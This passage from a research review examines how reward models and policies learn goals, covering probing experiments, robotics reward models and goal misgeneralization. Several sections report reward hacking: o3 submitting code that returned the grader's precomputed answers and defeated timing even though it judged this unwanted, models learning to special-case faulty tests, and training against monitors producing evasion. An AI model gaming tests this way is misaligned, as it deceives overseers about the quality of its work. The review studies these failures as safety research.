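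They then took the five layers that training had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to separate their activity into features. They wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the model's internal states for "great" and "okay" to estimate how positively the model represented "great". For "awful", they used the negative of its distance from "okay". They trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict these estimates from the activity, and compared its predictions with the dictionary.

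The probe's ordering of the words matched the dictionary's poorly. The rank correlations were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same order, and only the second was statistically distinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.09 means the probe put about 55 per cent of word pairs in the right order, against 50 per cent by chance. The probe was much better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign to 76–82 per cent of positive words and 84–92 per cent of negative words. One of its errors was "precious", which the dictionary rates at 2.7 and the probe put at −0.81.

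Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words that the policy seldom wrote, as one would expect, because a policy learns only from the scores of its own samples. But they acknowledge that a linear probe on five layers may be too crude to recover fine distinctions that the policy has learned.

In a second experiment, they trained models with DPO on human preferences for helpful, harmless answers, or on data that favoured toxic ones. Probes could then tell favoured from disfavoured texts at least 99.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the models represent the difference, but is little evidence that they learned it from this training. The researchers supplied the plus and minus signs themselves, and they report a baseline for a probe with random weights but not for the same probe on the model before fine-tuning. A pretrained model might represent toxic and polite texts just as distinctly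 without any feedback.

The probes also can't show that a policy acts on what it represents. To test this, Marks and colleagues switched off the features GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the sentiment task. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So the policies used some of these features a little, but most of their success at writing cheerful reviews depended on something else. The autoencoders may also have affected this result, since they sometimes produce features that the network doesn't have.

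### Cheating that the model can identify

Experiments with small models and artificial rewards don't show whether a capable assistant would act against a goal that it plainly recognises. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which one did. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, gave o3 tasks in programming and machine-learning research. One task was to write a faster version of a program. o3 instead submitted code that returned the answer the grader had already computed and kept the grader from timing it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

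The question alone can't explain the ten times o3 answered no, even though a question like that could prompt a model to admit fault whatever it had done. On some other tasks where o3 had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. So o3 recognised only some of its cheating as unwanted. Where it approved of its cheating, poor judgement is enough to explain the behaviour.

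How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. An earlier version cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broad collection of software tasks and in roughly 30 per cent of runs on a set of research tasks. On one research task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR notes that the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, which made cheating easier and may have given it the idea. The true rates could be higher, because METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed some that the other caught.

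Telling o3 what the user wanted made little difference. METR added four instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a cheating rate of 80 per cent (16 runs) with the original prompt and 95 per cent (19 runs) with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Chance could easily produce that difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, and that it may have treated some tasks as games in which unusual solutions are welcome. The people who did the same tasks had a financial stake in their scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

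METR's explanation is that cheating had earned high rewards in training and that o3 carried the habit over to similar tasks in the evaluation, where nothing it did was rewarded. This is a likely inference, but METR did not have access to the training rewards. If it is right, the problem began with those rewards, and o3's ability to recognise cheating didn't help because the rewards didn't depend on it.

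### Hacking after training on honest answers

Faulty scores can't explain the result of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which was cited earlier as evidence for Turner's view of reward. In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs, each checked by a few tests, one of which had the wrong expected output. A correct program fails that test, while a hack passes it by treating that case as an exception. When prompted to pass the tests no matter what, the model hacked 28 per cent of the time.

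The experimenters kept only honest programs, together with the reasoning that led to them. They read the examples, removed two or three hacks that an automatic check had missed, and were left with 146. Then they fine-tuned the model on these examples without the prompt that had urged it to hack, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting. The model hacked more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind. When they kept the original prompt during training, it hacked less.

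In 20 per cent of the training examples, the reasoning pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In one, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround "if required", and then wrote the correct function. Training on such examples still made the model more likely to give wrong answers later. The experimenters conclude that the habit of reasoning about the tests had more effect than the honest answers at the end.

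The effect depended on how much a model already hacked. The same 146 examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which initially hacked at high rates. That fits the earlier rule that training pushes hardest towards what a model doesn't already do. A model that seldom thinks about gaming the tests learns to think about it, while one that already games them regularly learns mostly from the honest endings. Even so, all of the models hacked more after this training than after training with the original prompt left in.

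The experimenters did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning is what matters. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models hack.

The two cases need different fixes. If METR's explanation of o3 is right, scoring the cheats as failures would have removed the incentive to cheat. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, a perfect judge of programs would have approved all 146 examples, even if it had been built from the policy's own weights. Only a judge that also looked at the reasoning could have rejected any of them.

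### Consulting its own judgement

A model that reasons in writing before it acts could in principle close the gap between recognising the goal and pursuing it. It could draft a plan, check whether the user would approve, and drop the plan if not. There is some evidence that reasoning helps. When Alpaca-30B reasoned in writing, its consistency rose from 54 to 63 per cent on sums and from 50 to 71 per cent on equation puzzles.

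But o3 also reasons before it acts. OpenAI ran a classifier built by METR over the private reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries and shared some of the results. In the flagged cases, the reasoning discussed cheating in much the same terms as the answers did, and o3 cheated anyway. It could have consulted its judgement before acting, but either didn't or didn't act on the result.

Whether a policy keeps checking its plans for cheating depends on how checking affects its reward. Suppose a scoring program gives a cheating solution 1 point and an honest one 0.4. The policy checks its plan in half of its attempts and drops any plan it judges to be cheating, but otherwise always cheats. The checked attempts score 0.4 and the others 1, so their advantages are −0.3 and +0.3, and training makes checking rarer. If the scoring program instead gives cheating solutions 0, the advantages become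 +0.2 and −0.2, and training makes checking more common, even though the policy's judgement is equally good in both cases.

Developers could make the check compulsory by asking the model about each plan and discarding any that it rejects. This would have stopped the cheating every time on the task where o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, but not on the tasks where o3 reliably approved of its own cheating.

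Developers could also use a judge's verdicts as rewards, so that the policy loses points whenever the judge calls its plan a cheat. METR warns against relying on this, citing experiments in which strong training against a monitor taught models to cheat in ways the monitor missed. It would prefer developers to use the judge to find flaws in the scoring program and then fix them.

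## Agents in games and robotics: pretrained rewards with and without a pretrained policy

What a language model learns from its rewards is hard to distinguish from what it already knew. The distinction is easier to make in games and robotics, where developers often combine a pretrained reward model with a policy that starts from random weights. Such a policy has no concepts at first, so it has to form them during training. In other systems, the policy and the rewards come from the same pretrained model.

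### Pretrained rewards for an untrained policy

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold poses that they described in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The rewards came from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the vectors of a matching picture and text point in similar directions. At each step, the simulator drew the robot, and the reward was

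r = cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the sentence's vector

The policy was a separate network. Judging by the published algorithm, its input was the simulator's description of the robot's body, not the picture.

The robot learned five of the eight poses perfectly, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64 per cent of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the attempts, and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

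CLIP's pretraining mattered a great deal. Policies rewarded by three smaller versions of CLIP never learned to kneel, while the policy rewarded by the largest version succeeded every time. More realistic colours raised the success rate for kneeling from 36 to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100. If the policy read only the simulator's numbers, neither change affected its inputs, so both must have worked by improving CLIP's scores.

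The experiment did not separate the intended goal from a proxy. The robot practised with one body, and the rater scored only that body. A policy that had learned to move certain joints to certain angles would have done as well as one with a concept of kneeling that also applied to a robot with longer legs. Without pretraining, little would have led the policy to form the broader concept.

In a simpler game, balancing a pole on a cart, Rocamonde and colleagues noticed that a policy could succeed without using CLIP's judgement. The standard game ends when the pole falls, so a policy given any positive reward learns to keep the pole up to collect more. They removed that rule before testing CLIP.

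More recent systems obtain the scores differently. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), a frozen vision-language model compares pairs of observations, and two smaller reward models learn from its choices. The policy still learns by standard reinforcement learning. *MARVL* (2026) reports that scores from vision-language models can fail to match a robot's progress even when it is pressing a button correctly.

### Correcting a misgeneralized goal in a maze

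Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, did test a goal separately from its proxy, using one of the maze games in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. A mouse earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in or near the upper right corner during training. The mouse learns to head for the corner. In test mazes, the cheese can be anywhere.

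The experimenters paused training about two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's runs. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 detected that seeking the cheese and seeking its location looked the same in the training mazes. The experimenters then ran the mouse in new mazes with the cheese in random places, recorded 158 runs, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. These choices trained a reward model, which replaced the game's reward for the rest of the mouse's training in the original mazes.

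The policy received the maze as an image, while GPT-4 received it as a grid of digits with a list of the mouse's coordinates. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it solved only 10 per cent of mazes itself. The reward model reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences, but when it predicted a preference, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time.

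The method improved scores in the test mazes for seven of the ten sizes of training region. The gain was largest at size 4, where the cheese was often near the corner but not in it. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model may have learned to penalize a mouse that ignored the cheese, but in those mazes a mouse that ran to the corner always found the cheese.

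So the improvement came from new feedback on runs where the cheese and the corner were in different places, and it took effect only when the later training mazes also separated them a little. This improvement isn't evidence that the mouse inherited GPT-4's concept of cheese. GPT-4 and the mouse shared no weights and received different kinds of input. Placing a few coins at random in CoinRun had a similar effect without any language model.

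### One representation for rewards and actions

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, used one pretrained network both to compute rewards and to process what the policy saw. The network, VIP, learned from videos of people doing everyday things. It turns each image o into a vector φ(o), arranged so that images from late in a video lie closer to its final image than earlier ones do. To set a robot a task, the developers supply an image g of the finished result. The reward for a step is the reduction in distance to that image:

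r = |φ(before) − φ(g)| − |φ(after) − φ(g)|

The policy also chooses its actions based on φ(o), and φ stays frozen. If φ doesn't encode a difference between two images, neither the reward nor the policy can respond to it.

This arrangement makes the reward and the policy more likely to agree, but they may agree on the wrong goal. Suppose the goal image shows a cup on a shelf with the robot's arm beside it, and φ records the cup's position with strength 1 and the arm's with strength 3. If the arm is beside the shelf but the cup is still on the table, the distance to the goal is 1. If the cup is on the shelf but the arm has moved away, the distance is 3. The failure therefore gets a higher reward than the success, and the policy can easily learn to move the arm and leave the cup, because the arm is also prominent in the policy's own input. The reward model in the earlier two-feature example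 could correct for a weak feature by giving it a larger weight, but a plain distance has no weights to adjust.

Ma and colleagues found that other pretrained image networks gave poor rewards when used this way, although they work well as input to a policy, so features that are useful to a policy may not produce useful rewards. In one test, a search program looked for the actions that VIP scored highest and solved about 30 per cent of the tasks. A longer search raised this to about 45 per cent with VIP but did worse with the other networks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. When VIP supplied both the rewards and the input to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the success rate was 40 per cent, well above the alternatives. But replacing VIP in that setup changes both the rewards and the policy's input, so the comparison can't show whether using the same network for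 both helped.

LIV, a related system, learns from videos with text descriptions, so that a sentence can also specify the goal.

### One pretrained model for the reward and the policy

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used a shared start. They began with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on recordings of people operating robots. The model learned to predict both the operator's next action and d, the number of steps left before the task would be finished. One copy then became the policy, and a frozen copy supplied the rewards:

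r = d(before) − d(after)

If the frozen copy estimates 30 remaining steps before an action and 28 after it, the reward is 2. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate rises to 45, the reward is −17. The two copies could come from different points in the fine-tuning.

This practice was much more efficient than collecting more demonstrations. In one comparison on a tabletop block-pushing task, 10 per cent more robot time spent practising raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 per cent. The model also improved in unfamiliar conditions.

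| Test | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, familiar blocks | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 3% more episodes |
| Simulated robot, after demonstrations on real ones | 22% | 59% | 3% more episodes |
| Real robots, a banana instead of blocks | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours on two robots |

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much the pretraining contributed by keeping the PaLI policy and changing the model behind the rewards. One alternative had PaLI's architecture but random initial weights. The other, Uni-PaLI, combined a vision model and a language model that had been pretrained separately and had never learned to relate images to text. Both received the same fine-tuning on demonstrations.

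PaLI rewards worked best, followed by Uni-PaLI rewards. Rewards from the model without pretraining worked worst, giving erratic results and barely helping when demonstrations were scarce. PaLI rewards produced better policies with 20 per cent of the demonstrations than Uni-PaLI rewards did with 80 per cent. Uni-PaLI rewards also led to much slower progress in the move from real robots to simulation.

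A benefit from sharing could explain these results, but better rewards would explain them just as well. A model without pretraining probably estimates the remaining steps less accurately, and inaccurate rewards would limit any policy's performance, whatever its starting weights.

The tests also did not include a case where the intended goal and a proxy required different behaviour. The banana was the only object on the table, so a policy that ignored the word "banana" and pushed whatever it found to the right place would also have succeeded. The task did require impressive skill, because the banana spins when pushed in the wrong place, and the policy learned to push it by the middle or the tips. But the policy had practised with the banana before the final measurement, so the result is better evidence of whether the reward model could handle a new object than of what the policy would do without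 further rewards.

In a task where two robot arms had to fit a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers added a small reward from the simulator for real success. A pretrained model shared by the policy and the reward can't supply a goal that neither copy can detect.

### Robots that judge with their own eyes

The PaLI policy is an example of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose rewarding such a model with its own frozen image encoder, the part that processes what the camera sees. They would store the encoder's vectors for the final images of successful demonstrations and score each new attempt by

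s = exp(−D/τ)

where D is the average squared distance from the attempt's final image to the nearest stored examples, and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance.

They plan to keep the original policy and train a small controller to correct its movements. The controller would take the same encoder's vectors as input, so the rewards and the corrections would depend on the same features. After imitation training, their robot arm put a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials, but they have not yet reported whether their rewards improve its performance.

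Schaffer and colleagues propose tests that include near misses, such as a cube beside the container, a cube held above it, or the wrong object inside it. These would be useful because the encoder may represent a cube held just above the container almost the same way as one resting inside. The reward would then be too high, and the controller would also have trouble distinguishing the two positions. For such cases, they suggest adding camera views or image sequences.

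*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a vision-language-action model by comparing its failed attempts with its successful ones, but it makes the comparison with V-JEPA 2, a separate video model. The paper reports strong performance and better generalization than existing methods. This suggests that a policy can learn well from rewards that don't use its own encoder, though it doesn't show whether a separate encoder works better than the policy's own.

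### When a shared trunk harms generalization

In games, the policy often shares layers with the critic, which predicts future reward. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two networks separate because training the critic can give the shared layers features that mislead the policy.

Two levels of a game called Ninja, for example, open with different backgrounds but call for the same move, to the right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and earns 10 points at the end of each. If a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for each step of delay, the opening scene of the shorter level is worth 10 × 0.99^24 = 7.86 points and that of the longer level 10 × 0.99^50 = 6.05. The end of the level isn't visible in the opening scene, so the easiest way for the critic to predict the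 difference is to memorize which background belongs to the shorter level. A policy built on the same layers may then start to depend on the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the critic its own network and trained the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less than values on how long a level is. They trained on 200 levels of each of 16 games. Their method scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones, relative to 100 for ordinary PPO, so most of the benefit was in generalization. When the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, the method did worse on new levels in the four games they tested, even though the critic still had its own network.

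The later evidence is more mixed. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that separate networks specialize. Compared with a shared network's features, the separate policy's features held 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's held 35 per cent more. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network that had four times as many weights. But training the policy's features to predict values helped when the training batches were large and varied, apparently because the features then captured what the levels had in common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists both better features and interference among the effects of sharing a network.

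The objection matters less for a reward model that recognises kneeling, since that doesn't require information about how long a level is. It applies more directly to rewards based on the steps remaining, because these are a kind of value estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained one network to predict both actions and remaining steps before splitting it into two copies, so their policy could have learned misleading features at that stage.

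Garcin and colleagues also tested whether a policy can gain a critic's knowledge without sharing any of its weights. After they separated the two networks in PPO, the policy's features held 37 per cent more information about values than those of a shared network. The critic, which could influence the policy only through scores (the advantages), had steered it towards situations that contained more of this information. The policy had not become better at extracting the information, since the fraction that its features captured hardly changed. This fits the earlier account of what a policy can learn from scores.

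### The experiment that would isolate sharing

To test whether sharing a backbone with the reward model helps a policy learn the intended goal, experimenters need to vary the policy's pretraining and the reward model's separately. They could build a policy and a reward model from each of two pretrained models, add a policy with no pretraining, and train each policy separately with each reward model.

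The task could be to push whichever block an instruction names. In training, the named block is always the one nearest the robot's arm, so "push the named block" and "push the nearest block" earn the same rewards. In the test, a different block is nearest. The table gives invented results for how often the policy pushes the named block in the test.

| Policy's pretraining | Rewards from A | Rewards from B |
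|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 45% |
| None | 35% | 20% |

In the first row, changing the reward model from B to A adds 20 points, which looks like a large benefit from sharing. But A's rewards also add 10 points for the policy built from B, where sharing should favour B's rewards. If F(p, r) is the result for policy p with rewards from r, the effect of sharing is

½ × [F(A, A) + F(B, B) − F(A, B) − F(B, A)] = ½ × (70 + 45 − 50 − 55) = 5 points

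The other 15 points come from A being the better reward model, and the last row shows the same 15-point difference where no sharing is possible. The formula cancels any general advantage one model has as a policy or as a source of rewards. It would give zero if pretraining helped policies learn the right goal but a shared backbone added nothing.

The experimenters should first check that both reward models prefer pushing the named block in the test situations, since otherwise faulty rewards could explain a failure. The reward models should be about equally accurate on the training attempts, with similar variance in their scores. But they must be able to make different mistakes, since identical scores would train identical policies. Any demonstrations used to prepare the policies must also keep the named block nearest, or the policies could learn the goal from the demonstrations.

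The policies also need similar skill, because it's hard to tell which block a robot is aiming for if it can't push accurately. This may be the hardest requirement. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to train policies from Uni-PaLI and from random weights, but these did far worse than the PaLI policy even after very long training, so they varied only the reward model. An easier task or extra demonstrations might close the gap. *VLM4VLA* (2026) describes a policy design that could also help, because it accepts different vision-language models and adds only a small network to turn their output into movements. It trains policies by imitation, so the experimenters would have to add the reinforcement learning.

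Ghasemipour and colleagues' ablation covers part of the first row, with a pretrained policy and three sources of reward, but it measured task success, not the choice between a goal and a proxy. The CLIP and maze experiments belong in the last row. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment with language models did not include a reward model from a second pretrained base.
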